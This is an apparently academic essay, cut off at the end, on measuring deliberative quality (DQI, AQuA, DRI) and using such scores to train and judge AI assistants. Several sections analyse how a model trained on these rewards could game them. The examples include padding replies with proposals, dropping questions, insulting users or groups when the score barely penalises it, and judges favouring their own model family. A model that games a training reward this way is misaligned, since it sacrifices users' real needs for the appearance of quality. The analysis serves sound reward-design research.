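Fleuß and colleagues point out that anyone who measures deliberation must first choose a theory of democracy. In liberal theories, as they describe them, politics should represent the preferences citizens already have, while in deliberative theories those preferences should form through inclusive debate. Bitonti and Gherghina, in *Conceptualising and measuring deliberative quality*, likewise find that the existing instruments differ in their normative assumptions. A researcher who picks the DQI commits only herself and her readers to its theory, but a developer who trains an assistant on it applies Habermas's theory to all its users, including some who don't know it and some who disagree with it.

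The difficulty is greater across cultures. Zaghouani notes that the Arabic term *shura*, or consultation, carries religious and communal authority that the Western idea of deliberation lacks. Among Wolof speakers in Senegal, *demokaraasi* emphasises community solidarity and collective security over a choice between candidates. Zaghouani warns that training on preferences can impose outside norms on a community when the data comes from elsewhere. Conventions of civility also vary, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that some express hierarchy more than respect.

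This objection is awkward for supporters of discourse ethics. They hold that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free discussion. That test should also apply to the norm that assistants ought to score well on the DQI, but developers have not held that discussion with their users.

The best reply is that a developer has to choose some standard. Training an assistant to please each user also favours a view of politics, in which citizens are customers, and users did not agree to that either. Letting users pick their own standard would respect consent better, but some would pick flattery. Because their votes affect other people, the shopkeeper's neighbours have an interest in whether she hears about the bridge.

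Consent is also easier to presume for some parts of the standard than for others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find that insults, threats and attempts to wreck public debate are unacceptable under both liberal and republican accounts of democracy, even though the two differ on how far civility should restrain speech. Honesty and a willingness to justify oneself tend to count as virtues under both. A developer can therefore defend training an assistant to be accurate, give reasons and describe the other side fairly. Appeals to the common good and offers of compromise are more disputed, so the case for training them into every assistant is weaker.

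Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want such questions settled openly and legitimately, with public participation. A developer could ask citizens' assemblies in several countries which qualities an assistant should have. This would be fairer than letting a few employees decide, although people who distrust deliberation might object to the method. The developer could partly address their objection by publishing the standard and letting users turn off the disputed parts, such as suggesting compromises they didn't ask for.

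## Combining the indicators into one score

A developer who only wants to evaluate an assistant can publish its results on all seven indicators and let readers weigh them, but training needs a single score for each reply. If one reply gives the shopkeeper better reasons and another is fairer to the council, the formula that combines the indicators determines which reply the training reinforces.

The DQI has no standard procedure for combining its categories into one score, as Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From DQI to C-DQI*. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) survey the index's successive versions and give special attention to the validity problems that arise when researchers combine the indicators.

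### How the 2003 paper built its index

Steenbergen and colleagues expected the indicators to rise and fall roughly together, so that their sum would measure one thing. But for the 1998 House of Commons debate, they dropped participation, constructive politics and the group-interest code because none of the three varied between speeches.

This left three indicators that the coders had scored for all 56 speeches: level of justification (0–3), respect toward groups (0–2) and a yes-or-no code for appeals to the common good (0–1). The average correlation between them was 0.794. From this the researchers calculated alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of indicators ranks the same speeches. For $k$ indicators with an average correlation of $\bar r$,

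$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r} = \frac{3 \times 0.794}{1 + 2 \times 0.794} \approx 0.92.$$

The maximum is 1, so 0.92 is very good. The researchers simply added the three codes, which gave speeches scores between 1 and 6, with an average of about 4.

A high alpha shows that the indicators are correlated, but not why they are. One possible reason is that longer speeches tend to score higher on all of them. A speaker can raise each code by making the relevant kind of statement once or twice, and speaking longer rarely lowers any code. In the debate, main speakers averaged 5.5 on the index and everyone else averaged 2.9. The main speakers may have argued better, but they presumably also had more time to speak.

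All five remaining indicators applied in only nine speeches, and in those, respect toward demands correlated negatively with each of the other four, from −0.43 to −0.83, so Steenbergen and colleagues left it out of the score. They guessed that the cause was Britain's competitive party system or the recent election, after which both parties may have wanted to stress their differences. They expected the pattern to disappear across a wider range of debates. Nine speeches are far too few to tell whether they were right. Two of the other indicators had a correlation of 1.000 in the same speeches, probably because the sample was so small.

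### What a negative correlation means for a target

If the MPs who argued best really were the most contemptuous of other people's proposals, including respect toward demands in the sum would obscure that pattern. A speech that gave strong reasons but sneered at a proposal could get the same total as one that gave weak reasons but praised it, so the total would be a poor measure of either quality. Leaving the indicator out gives researchers a clearer measure.

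It gives a developer a worse target, because contempt for demands no longer lowers the score. For example, this reply to the shopkeeper gets the maximum of 6, with 3 for justification, 1 for the common good and 2 for respect toward groups: "Vote for the ban. The whole city will breathe cleaner air, and fewer cars mean fewer accidents. Our pensioners have earned a safe town centre. Your demand to keep the traffic is ludicrous."

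Putting the indicator back would help, but in a sum, a high score on one indicator can still offset a low score on another. If the model more readily gives two complete reasons when it is scornful, it can lose 2 points for respect toward the demand, gain 3 for justification and end up with a higher total. However, the negative correlation only describes how a few MPs spoke. An assistant can give good reasons and treat a demand fairly in the same reply, and training can produce such replies if the reward includes both. Researchers drop an indicator that correlates negatively with the others because it seems to measure something else. A developer who cares about that other quality has a reason to keep the indicator, since none of the others measures it.

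Strong positive correlations cause the opposite problem. *AURA* (2025) describes a survey chatbot trained by reinforcement learning. Its score for the quality of people's answers combines length, self-disclosure, emotion and specificity. Length and disclosure correlated at 0.86. A correlation that high raises alpha, which researchers usually want, but here it meant that equal weights would have rewarded much the same thing twice. The designers therefore weighted length and disclosure at 0.20 each, emotion at 0.35 and specificity at 0.25.

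### Even equal weights involve a choice

When the raw codes are added together, an indicator with a longer scale can contribute more points. Shizgal and colleagues, who score committee meetings in the Israeli parliament, instead rescale every indicator to run from 1 to 4 and take the average. The two methods can rank replies differently. Suppose one reply gets 3 for justification and 0 for constructive politics, while another gets 1 and 2. Both have a raw total of 3. After rescaling, the well-argued reply averages 2.5 and the one that proposes a compromise averages 3, because each step on the shorter constructive politics scale now counts for more.

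A sum can still help detect small changes. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 391 groups of three Americans discuss a policy by text chat. Beforehand, each member of some groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning, while members of other groups watched an unrelated video. A language model coded the messages on seven indicators, with engagement replacing participation, and the researchers added up the codes. The chatbot groups scored 0.23 points higher than the video groups, a statistically significant difference, although no single indicator differed significantly between these two conditions.

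However, about 0.19 of the 0.23-point gain came from justification, respect toward counterarguments and constructive politics, and only 0.01 came from respect toward demands. Someone who saw only the total might think the discussions had improved in every way.

### How AQuA calculates its score

AQuA replaces equal weights with weights estimated from readers' judgments. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *AQuA*, built it for comments in online discussions:

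1. Trained coders marked features of German comments, most of them from the Facebook pages of four news outlets. Each feature received a code from 0 (clearly absent) to 3 (clearly present).
2. The researchers used 13,069 of these comments to train and test 20 adapters, small add-ons to a general language model. Each adapter predicts the code for one feature.
3. For 1,742 comments, nine lay readers each judged whether the comment enriched the discussion, and the majority decided.
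4. The weight of a feature is the correlation between the trained coders' codes and this yes-or-no verdict.
5. To score a new comment, the program multiplies each predicted code by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, if $f_k(x)$ is the predicted code of comment $x$ for feature $k$, and $w_k$ is that feature's weight, then

$$s(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\,f_k(x).$$

The lowest possible sum is about −1.67 and the highest about 4.99. A final step rescales the result to run from 0 to 5:

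$$\text{AQuA}(x) = 5 \times \frac{s(x)+1.67}{4.99+1.67}.$$

These are some of the weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | 0.395 |
| Justifies a statement | 0.290 |
| Refers to another user's person or characteristics | 0.211 |
| Is relevant to the topic | 0.209 |
| Claims a fact | 0.183 |
| Adds knowledge | 0.147 |
| Expresses respect or thanks | 0.007 |
| Refers to the content of other comments | −0.028 |
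| Insults someone | −0.059 |
| Asks a genuine question | −0.073 |
| States an opinion | −0.111 |
| Uses sarcasm | −0.152 |

Two replies to the shopkeeper show what these weights do. The codes are illustrative, and the trained adapters might assign others.

- **The bridge reply:** "The plan sends the centre's traffic over the old bridge. Engineers tested it in March and found that it can't bear the load, so it could collapse. The council could strengthen it before the ban starts." With a 3 for relevance, fact, justification, solution and added knowledge, the sum is 3 × (0.209 + 0.183 + 0.290 + 0.395 + 0.147), or about 3.67.
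- **The question:** "Thank you, that's a fair point about customers. Do they drive because they carry heavy goods, or because no bus runs from their villages?" With a 3 for relevance, question, reference to content and respect, the sum is 3 × (0.209 − 0.073 − 0.028 + 0.007), or about 0.34.

After rescaling, the bridge reply scores 4.01 and the question scores 1.51. A text with none of the 20 features would score 1.25, only 0.26 less than the question, even though the assistant may need the answer.

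### What a model trained on AQuA would learn

A model could most reliably raise this score by proposing a solution in every reply, even to someone who faces a yes-or-no ballot next week. It would add facts and reasons to the proposal, and would learn to stop asking questions and avoid mentioning what the user had said. Telling the shopkeeper how to vote would probably count as an opinion and lower the score by up to 0.33 points before rescaling, even though she asked for advice.

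The model would gain almost nothing by being respectful and lose little by being rude. The worst code for insults subtracts 0.18 points, while the best code for a solution adds 1.19. A reply that called the shopkeeper a fool and then suggested free parking by the station would score about one point higher than a reply that did neither.

These are odd lessons for an assistant, but the weights may still describe online comments well. Someone reading a long thread under a news article may well find proposals more enriching than other people's questions. When Behrendt and colleagues applied AQuA to the Europolis discussions, the three lowest-scoring contributions were all questions. In one, the speaker admitted not knowing what the group was discussing. An observer might reasonably rank that question below a developed argument, though the group may have needed somebody to ask it.

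The method also makes some weights poor guides to how much a feature matters. A correlation tends to be small when a feature is rare. About 96% of the comments used to derive the weights contained no insult, so the weight for insults would be modest even if every insult had ruined a comment for its readers. The correlations also do not separate the effect of one feature from that of another. Questions may have a negative weight partly because comments with questions often give no reasons.

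The weight for referring to another user's person is the third largest, but only one of the 178 comments coded for this feature scored above zero. Behrendt and colleagues call the result surprising, since the literature on deliberation values engagement with people's positions, not their personal traits. Discrimination also has a slightly positive weight (0.029), based on eight comments. A researcher can dismiss such results as noise, but a model trained on the score would still receive extra points each time it commented on the user's character.

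A developer could estimate new weights from judgments of an assistant's replies. If the judges were users, the weights would probably favour flattery, so people with no stake in the conversation would be better judges. AQuA's design has the advantage that its weights do not depend only on what a few researchers value. Because all 20 codes remain visible, a developer can also see why a reply scored well. But new weights would still reflect only the replies that the judges had read. Once training led the assistant to make a proposal in every reply, judges might find proposals tiresome, and the developer would have to estimate the weights again.

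### How high is high enough?

None of these formulas sets a score that a good reply should reach. John Dryzek criticized the DQI for this in 2007, calling it "just a comparative measure". It can show that one debate was better than another, but not that either was good enough by any theoretical standard.

Bächtiger and Lindell explain that a standard is hard to set because someone would have to decide, for example, how often speakers must give complete reasons before a whole debate counts as reasoned. They instead look for a benchmark in a debate that went unusually well. Their best case is a series of Swiss committee meetings in the 1990s about a new constitutional article on languages, the subject of René Rhinow's withdrawn proposal. The politicians met behind closed doors, the issue was not very polarised, and they wanted a result that every language group could accept. Independent coders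 had judged four of the sessions to be close to the deliberative ideal.

| Share of speeches with: | Four best Swiss sessions | Parliamentary debates in four countries | Europolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated or in-depth justification | 68% | 39% | 10% |
| Appeal to the common good | 31% | 15% | 16% |
| Explicit respect for counterarguments | 39% | 12% | 16% |

Even in the best sessions, most speeches did not appeal to the common good or explicitly value a counterargument, and 13% gave no complete reason. A developer who rewarded the top code on every indicator in every reply would be asking for something these politicians never did, and would probably get formulaic replies.

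Bächtiger and Lindell also doubt that one standard suits every setting. Citizens have less time than politicians to prepare arguments. Public debates in parliament may serve mainly to set out reasons in full, while private meetings are better suited to listening. By the same logic, neither the Swiss committee nor Europolis is a benchmark for an assistant. A developer could still copy the method by asking experienced advisers to choose excellent replies to questions like the shopkeeper's and then coding those replies. The results would show how often a good adviser proposes a compromise or asks a question first.

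Existing cut-offs for AQuA do not establish where a training reward should level off. Behrendt and colleagues used a score of 2.3 to separate constructive from unconstructive comments on news articles, but they chose that number because it worked best on the same comments. Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling (2024), in *Supporting Online Discussions*, added AQuA to the citizen participation platform adhocracy+, where it highlights up to three top comments that pass a threshold. Operators can set this threshold for each discussion, which works for choosing comments to display because someone can look at the discussion and adjust the number. Nobody can do this for each reply when a model is being trained, and if the reward never levels off, the model will keep adding whatever raises the score.

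### Sums and minimum levels

A sum lets strength on one indicator make up for failure on another. The alternative is to set a minimum for each indicator and require a reply to meet all of them. Scudder's listening index, which has a strict order of priority, partly works this way. Flechtner applies the same principle to groups of language models, treating good discussion, gains in shared reasoning and diverse perspectives as separate necessary conditions for deliberation. A group that fails any of them cannot be said to deliberate, but meeting all three does not prove that it does.

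Suppose a developer requires at least 2 for justification, 1 for respect toward groups and 2 for respect toward counterarguments. Here are two replies:

- "Vote against it. The old bridge can't bear the extra traffic, and your customers come by car, so your takings will fall. Cleaner air is a fair point, but cyclists are spoilt brats." This gets 3, 0 and 3, a total of 6.
- "Vote against it, because it sends all the traffic over the old bridge, which can't bear the load. Supporters say that the air will be cleaner." This gets 2, 1 and 2, a total of 5.

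The sum favours the reply that insults cyclists. Under the minimum levels, only the reply without the insult passes.

Minimum levels also remove the incentive to pile up reasons, since a reply that already passes gains nothing by adding another. But they make coding errors matter more. Suppose a reply just meets the minimum on all seven indicators, and an AI judge wrongly marks it down on each one time in ten. If the errors are independent, the reply passes only 0.9⁷ of the time, or about 48%. In a sum, the same errors would usually lower its score by a point or so. Minimum levels can also prevent training from favoring better replies. If all the replies a model writes to a prompt fail, they get the same reward, even if some are much closer to passing than others. And a minimum for constructive politics would fail any honest answer to a yes-or-no ballot question if the answer offered no compromise.

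Combining the two methods would therefore make sense. A developer could set minimums for the few faults that nothing should excuse, such as insulting a group or ignoring the main argument on the other side, and add up the remaining indicators with a cap on each. The cap on justification could be two complete reasons, as in the original DQI. Asking the shopkeeper why her customers drive would still earn no points unless the developer added a code for useful questions.

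## How accurately machines code discourse quality

The total can only be as good as the codes that go into it, however a developer combines the indicators. Bosley (2024) estimates in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* that expert coding costs about $10 per speech. Training can require scores for millions of replies, so in practice the coder has to be an AI judge, a language model that scores text by a written scheme.

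### What two human coders achieved

The obvious standard for an AI judge is the 91.5% agreement that Steiner and Steenbergen reached in 2003. Kappa is a stricter standard, because it corrects for agreement by chance. Let $p_o$ be the share of speeches on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if each handed out their usual mix of codes at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

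The two coders agreed on respect toward counterarguments for 89.3% of speeches. But they thought the scale did not apply to most speeches, so chance would have produced about 76% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.893 − 0.757) / (1 − 0.757), or about 0.56. They agreed on level of justification for only 73.2% of speeches, but they spread those codes more evenly, so chance would have produced only about 30% agreement. Kappa is therefore higher, at 0.62. Steenbergen and colleagues report kappas of 0.75 for respect toward groups and 0.84 for respect toward demands, the highest for any of the main scales.

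These two had helped invent the scheme, whereas a newly trained coder has only the written instructions and some practice, and an AI judge often has only the instructions.

### Agreement and validity

A measure is *valid* if it captures the quality it is supposed to capture, and agreement between coders does not show that it does. For example, two AI judges that both scored justification by counting the word "because" would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. But they would give no marks to the warning that the old bridge "can't bear the load, so the bridge could collapse", and full marks to "Vote against it because it's silly and because I say so."

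AI judges are at particular risk of sharing the same errors, because language models learn from much the same text. Researchers usually check the judges' scores against those of careful human coders. This works only if the human coders agree with one another, since a machine's score cannot match two different human scores.

### From word lists to language models

The simplest automated methods count words. Later ones train a classifier on hand-coded text or fine-tune a small language model, as AQuA does with its adapters. The newest prompt a large language model with the coding instructions. *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 50 metrics of all these kinds on 3,862 hand-coded YouTube and Twitter comments about television news.

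Some of the simple methods were crude. A program detected whether commenters were responding to one another by searching for @-mentions, and detected incivility by searching for words from lists of insults. One measure of complex thinking was the number of words with six or more letters. Stolwijk and colleagues found that this number correlated with comment length at 0.98, so they replaced it with the percentage of such words.

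The newer methods generally did better, but the size of the improvement depended on the concept, and models of the same type varied widely. In preliminary tests of identifying rational comments, Llama 3.1 had an F1 score of 0.46, GPT-4o 0.30 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.24, an order that the models' general reputations would not have predicted. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method finds most of the rational comments and wrongly includes few others.

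The human codes were part of the problem. The coders agreed on rationality for 70% of comments, but Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was only 0.23, compared with 0.67 for incivility. People agree much more easily on whether a comment is rude than on whether it contains reasoning, and the same difference appears in most of the later studies.

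### Prompting a model to apply the index

Bosley tested whether models could apply the DQI itself. He matched about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress with experts' codes and set aside a fifth of the speeches for testing. The prompt contained the theory behind the index, the coding rules, excerpts from up to four preceding speeches, and between 0 and 100 coded examples.

Without examples, GPT-4o's codes were on average 0.67 points away from the experts'. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek Coder 2 were off by just under a point. Adding examples reduced the error, mostly over the first 25 or so, and brought the best models below half a point. The most accurate model chose exactly the same code as the experts 68% of the time. But for level of justification, extra examples made most models worse. The prompt included only the first 3,000 characters of each speech, so a model could miss a reason that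 came later.

Bosley's 2024 draft describes these results as human-level, but it assumes that a good coder would be off by about one point instead of comparing the results with a second human coder's. That standard is far too lenient for the shorter scales. Respect toward groups runs from 0 to 2, so a program that gave every speech a 1 would never be off by more than a point. The published version, Bosley (2025), tested models from OpenAI and Google and has a better basis for its comparison because it uses standard reliability measures. It again finds performance comparable to that of human annotators, with little improvement beyond 25 to 50 examples.

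### Four models and two people on Commons debates

Liu's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, shows how much the measured accuracy of machine coding depends on the choice of statistic. Liu took 200 excerpts from House of Commons debates on public safety, and he and a trained collaborator separately coded them for justification, respect for groups and engagement with counterarguments. Four models (two versions of Claude, plus Llama and Qwen) scored each excerpt five times, and Liu combined their scores by taking medians.

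He had planned to rely on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. When kappa came out very low, he made Gwet's AC1 the main measure instead. AC1 assumes less chance agreement when one code dominates.

| | Two humans, AC1 | Two humans, kappa | Models and Liu, AC1 | Models and Liu, kappa | Models and collaborator, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
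| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The change to AC1 is easiest to defend for respect for groups. Both coders coded about nine in ten excerpts as neutral, and kappa can be low in such cases even when coders rarely disagree. Still, a developer mainly wants to know whether a judge notices the unusual reply that insults or defends a group, and a high AC1 can come almost entirely from agreement on neutral replies.

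The low kappa for counterarguments reflects a real disagreement between Liu and his collaborator. Liu gave the top code to 47.5% of the excerpts, and his collaborator gave it to 1%. Liu counted reframing an opposing position as answering it, while his collaborator required an explicit rebuttal. The models matched Liu on 45% of excerpts and his collaborator on 67%. Coding every excerpt 0 would have matched Liu on 50.5% and his collaborator on 93%.

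Liu tested whether the models could replace a human coder by checking whether they agreed with him about as well as his collaborator did. They passed on all three scales, but this test is easy to pass when two people barely agree. Liu accepts that the models should not code counterarguments alone and attributes the problem to the wording of the instructions. This is plausible, since the four models agreed with one another better than the two people did. He thinks the models can code justification and respect for groups without a human. The kappas for justification do not support this, because they do not show which of the two people the models should have matched.

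The thesis rules out some simpler explanations for the disagreement. The models were fairly consistent, giving the same justification score all five times for 69% of excerpts. Their scores also agreed with Liu's as well on debates from 2025 as on older ones, which were more likely to be in their training data.

### Schemes that models find easier to apply

If models apply the DQI poorly, a developer could have them write a scheme they can apply better. Shizgal and colleagues tried this with transcripts of 100 Israeli committee meetings. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write one scheme from academic papers on deliberation and others from ten other transcripts. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a model specialised in Hebrew, then applied these schemes, a hybrid scheme and the DQI itself to the 100 meetings.

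To check validity, the researchers had GPT-6-luna classify each run of three consecutive turns as good or bad deliberation, then averaged the results for each meeting.

| Scheme | Agreement between models (alpha) | Correlation with GPT-6-luna's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| From transcripts (three versions) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.59–0.62 |
| From academic papers | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Hybrid | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| DQI | 0.40 | 0.59 |

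The schemes derived from transcripts produced the most agreement, but partly because they measure different things. They have no category for level of justification, where agreement between models using the DQI was close to chance (alpha 0.08). One of them instead includes "procedural decorum", meaning whether people wait their turn and avoid shouting, where agreement was very high (alpha 0.83). A developer who kept only the categories that models agree on would therefore drop level of justification and keep decorum, even though assistants don't have a problem with shouting.

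The 0.08 probably understates how well the models would do on an assistant's replies. The DQI scores one speech at a time, but these models scored segments of up to 1,500 words, with about 50 turns on average. They had to give each segment the highest level it reached. Most long segments probably contain two complete justifications, which would leave few real differences between segments for the models to agree on. The shopkeeper's assistant writes only a few sentences, which a judge can read as a unit.

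The last column is not conclusive evidence of which scheme is best, because the differences are small for 100 meetings and the judge, GPT-6-luna, is itself an AI. It matched human verdicts on 82% of 50 test exchanges, but the researchers had first discarded those on which their human annotators disagreed, which were presumably the hardest.

### Two AI judges and two human annotators

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison for current models, because two model judges and two people scored some of the same text. The text came from 35 debates among simulated Korean citizens, all played by GPT-6-sol. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all 630 turns and could see the discussion that preceded each one. They used shortened versions of the DQI's scales, with a single scale for all kinds of respect, plus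 a yes-or-no code for reciprocity (whether the speaker responds to a specific earlier point). Agreement between the two models, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.66 on respect, 0.71 on reciprocity, 0.43 on the common good and 0.27 on justification.

Two of the authors, both native Korean speakers, then coded 105 of the turns without seeing the judges' scores. These are the kappas for those turns:

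| | Two humans | A human and a judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.19 | 0.03–0.32 | 0.27 |
| Common good | 0.24 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.49 |
| Respect | 0.64 | 0.25–0.70 | 0.72 |
| Reciprocity | 0.28 | 0.27–0.59 | 0.80 |

The judges agreed with each other more than the people did on every scale. This is fairly reassuring for respect, because the people also agreed with each other, although at least one pairing of a person with a judge showed poor agreement. It is less reassuring for the common good, because both judges gave higher scores on average than either person did. The judges averaged 1.21 and 1.48 out of 2, while the people averaged 0.93 and 0.59, so some of the judges' agreement may come from a shared tendency to score high.

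The two human coders disagreed about how strictly to score justification. One gave an average of 1.36 out of 3 and the other 2.39, with both model judges in between. A stronger model could not fix this, because nobody has established which coder was right. Steiner and Steenbergen settled such disagreements by rereading the speech and discussing it until both were convinced. A developer could do the same with a few hundred assistant replies and give the judge the decisions as examples. These could show, for instance, whether "your customers come by car, so your takings will fall" counts as a complete justification without stating that the customers would not walk.

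Despite their disagreements, both people scored justification lower in the third round of a debate than in the first, and so did both judges. Their averages can therefore show a real change even when their scores for a single turn are unreliable.

### What biases an AI judge

An AI judge might favour text from its own model family. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol score its own debates, it gave them an average of 2.75 out of 3 for justification, compared with 1.95 from the other two judges. This 0.8-point gap is nearly three times the fall in justification that the other judges found during the debates. The researchers excluded GPT-6-sol as a judge from their main results.

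This looks like favouritism, but the evidence is not conclusive. GPT-6-sol did not score debates written by another model, so it may be lenient about justification no matter who wrote the text. It was less generous on other measures, scoring the common good about as Gemini did and finding fewer distinct reasons in the debates than Claude did. To test for favouritism, a developer could have several models answer the shopkeeper and each score all the replies. High scores for every model's replies would suggest a lenient judge, while high scores mainly for its own would suggest a biased one. Until this is tested, it is sensible not to let a model grade text from its own model family.

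Length is harder to deal with, because a longer reply often contains more complete reasons and should then score higher under the DQI. A model would be biased if it gave a higher score for extra words that add no reason. Style could also bias the score, even though the bridge warning contains the same inference in formal prose as in broken English. Liu told his models to ignore length, fluency, party and the speaker's identity, but neither he nor Jang and colleagues tested whether such biases affected the scores. A developer could easily test this by padding a reply with pleasantries, or rewriting it in plainer words, and checking that its score stays the same.

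The way a developer asks for a score also matters. *Measuring scalar constructs in social science with LLMs* reports that models cluster their answers around arbitrary numbers when asked for a score directly. They did better when comparing two texts at a time. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, worked better still. For example, if a model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 2 and 40% to a score of 3, the result is 2.4, which distinguishes a doubtful 2 from a clear one. Comparing pairs, however, shows only which reply gives better reasons, and both might give none.

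### Which scores are good enough for which use

A developer comparing two assistants needs accurate average scores. If a judge's random error on a single reply is typically about 0.8 points, the error in the average over 1,000 replies is 0.8/√1000, or about 0.03 points. A judge that overrates both assistants equally still ranks them correctly. But scoring more replies doesn't remove a bias towards one assistant, so the judges should come from different model families than the assistants.

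On this basis, AI judges can already compare assistants on respect, at least when the developer also has people code a sample. They can probably compare them on justification too, though a difference of a tenth of a point would mean little. Scores for the common good are riskier to use, since the judges may score one style of reply more generously than another. No one can rely on the scores for counterarguments, the most important indicator for detecting sycophancy, until the instructions define what counts as an answer. Accurate coding of respect in general does not solve this problem, because a judge can recognise a polite tone without recognising whether a speaker has dealt with an argument.

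Machine coding of constructive politics has hardly been tested properly. Bosley's models were off by less than half a point on it, but a program that always answered 0 would do as well if mediating proposals are as rare in Congress as they were in the 1998 Commons debate. All these studies coded what politicians, online commenters or simulated citizens said. An assistant's replies to people like the shopkeeper differ from speeches in length, tone and purpose, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with human coders on those replies.

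Training is more demanding because the developer's system has to rank individual replies to the same prompt, and these often differ only slightly. Current judges can probably pick out a reply that insults cyclists, but they are much less reliable at deciding which of two civil replies justifies its advice better. At a kappa of 0.27, Claude and Gemini would often disagree about this, so an assistant trained with Claude as judge could learn noticeably different habits from one trained with Gemini.

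## Whether a high score shows that deliberation took place

Even a judge that coded every speech correctly would be coding only what people said, which shows only indirectly whether they listened or were willing to revise their views. A high score is evidence of deliberation only if people whose speeches score high usually also listen and are willing to revise their views.

In *Conclusion and research outlook*, the final chapter of their 2004 book on parliaments, Steiner and colleagues accept that agreement between coders is not enough to show that their index measures what philosophers mean by deliberation. Their main evidence that it does is that differences in scores largely fitted what deliberative theory says about the causes and consequences of good debate. They call this encouraging but do not claim to be certain. They also found that speakers who justify their demands well do not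 always respect other people's arguments, so they often had to analyse the indicators separately. Anyone who claims that better debates have better results therefore needs to say which indicator they used to judge the debates.

### Changed minds, agreement and fairness

In one experiment, the groups with better discussions changed their minds less, although many researchers treat a change of opinion as a sign of successful deliberation. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, had 122 students in Geneva discuss whether foreigners who had lived there legally for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. The students talked in twelve groups for about 75 minutes. Moderators asked some groups to begin by stating and justifying their positions, others not to take a position at the start, and the rest to discuss relevant values and facts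 for about 40 minutes before taking one.

| | Position first | No position at the start | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change of opinion, on a 0–10 scale | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Contributions with no relevant content | 7% | 16% | 15% |
| Significant gain in factual knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |

In the groups that began without positions, people moved towards what the rest of their group had thought beforehand. This looks more like conformity than persuasion. These groups also became less favourable to foreigners' political rights, by 1.4 points on average. Baccaro and colleagues find this troubling because most political theorists who write about the question think long-term residents should be able to vote. But whether the change was unfair depends on whether those theorists are right, so the experiment is weak evidence that better discussion leads to fairer decisions.

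It also does not show that good discussion stops people from changing their minds. Students who had stated a position in public may have feared losing face if they abandoned it, however good the discussion was. The three kinds of group also did not differ significantly in how often people justified a position, the measure closest to the DQI.

Results from Europolis are mixed. Low scorers on the DQI changed their opinions about as much as high scorers. According to Baccaro and colleagues, David Sanders (2012) found no robust predictor of opinion change there. But Gerber and colleagues (2014) studied thirteen of the small groups and found that statements backed by reasons produced more change.

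A much larger study also suggests that reasons matter. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) had language models rate 6,232 statements from an online deliberative poll at 38 American colleges and universities. The more a group's statements favoured a proposal, the further the group members' opinions moved towards supporting it. This link was stronger when people justified their statements, but saying something new did not strengthen it. The link also held, a little more weakly, for members who had not spoken on the proposal.

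This is only a correlation, and the briefing materials might have persuaded people before they spoke. The justification score also came from the scheme that gives higher scores for examples and anecdotes, so the list of closed shops would have raised it. Other research that Goyal and colleagues cite found that personal experiences change opinions too, and those add little to a score on the 2003 index.

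Discussion does not reliably bring agreement. In a poll across 32 countries, Goyal and colleagues found that participants' opinions moved further apart on 39% of the questions and closer together on the rest. Among people who only answered the surveys, opinions moved apart on just 3% of the questions. Discussion also changed the order of opinions, so that some of a proposal's keenest supporters ended up favouring it less than other participants did. This reshuffling, which an average would hide, suggests that people reconsidered their views rather than simply moving closer together.

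So neither agreement nor a change of opinion is a good test of whether people deliberated. The shopkeeper could listen carefully to every argument for the car ban and still oppose it, while her neighbour could switch sides because everyone else at the table had.

### Shared reasoning without agreement

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) tests instead whether the members of a group connect their reasons to their conclusions in the same way. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, explain the procedure. Before and after a discussion, each participant privately completes a survey in two parts:

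- **Considerations:** they rate about 20 to 40 statements of fact, value or belief, such as "shops in the centre depend on drivers".
- **Preferences:** they rank a few policies, such as banning cars, banning them only at weekends, or leaving the streets open.

For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similar their considerations are and how similar their preferences are. Both figures are rank correlations, which run from 1 (the same order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (the reverse order). If $C_i$ and $P_i$ are participant $i$'s considerations and preferences, $\rho$ is the correlation and $n_p$ is the number of pairs, then

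$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|.$$

The researchers take the average gap between the two correlations, double it and subtract the result from 1. A group in which every gap is zero scores 1, and random answers score about 0. A gap can be as large as 2, so the formula allows scores down to −3, although Flechtner gives −1 as the minimum.

Here are two pairs of residents before they discuss the car ban:

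| Pair | Similarity of considerations | Similarity of preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper and a cyclist | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Two pensioners | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

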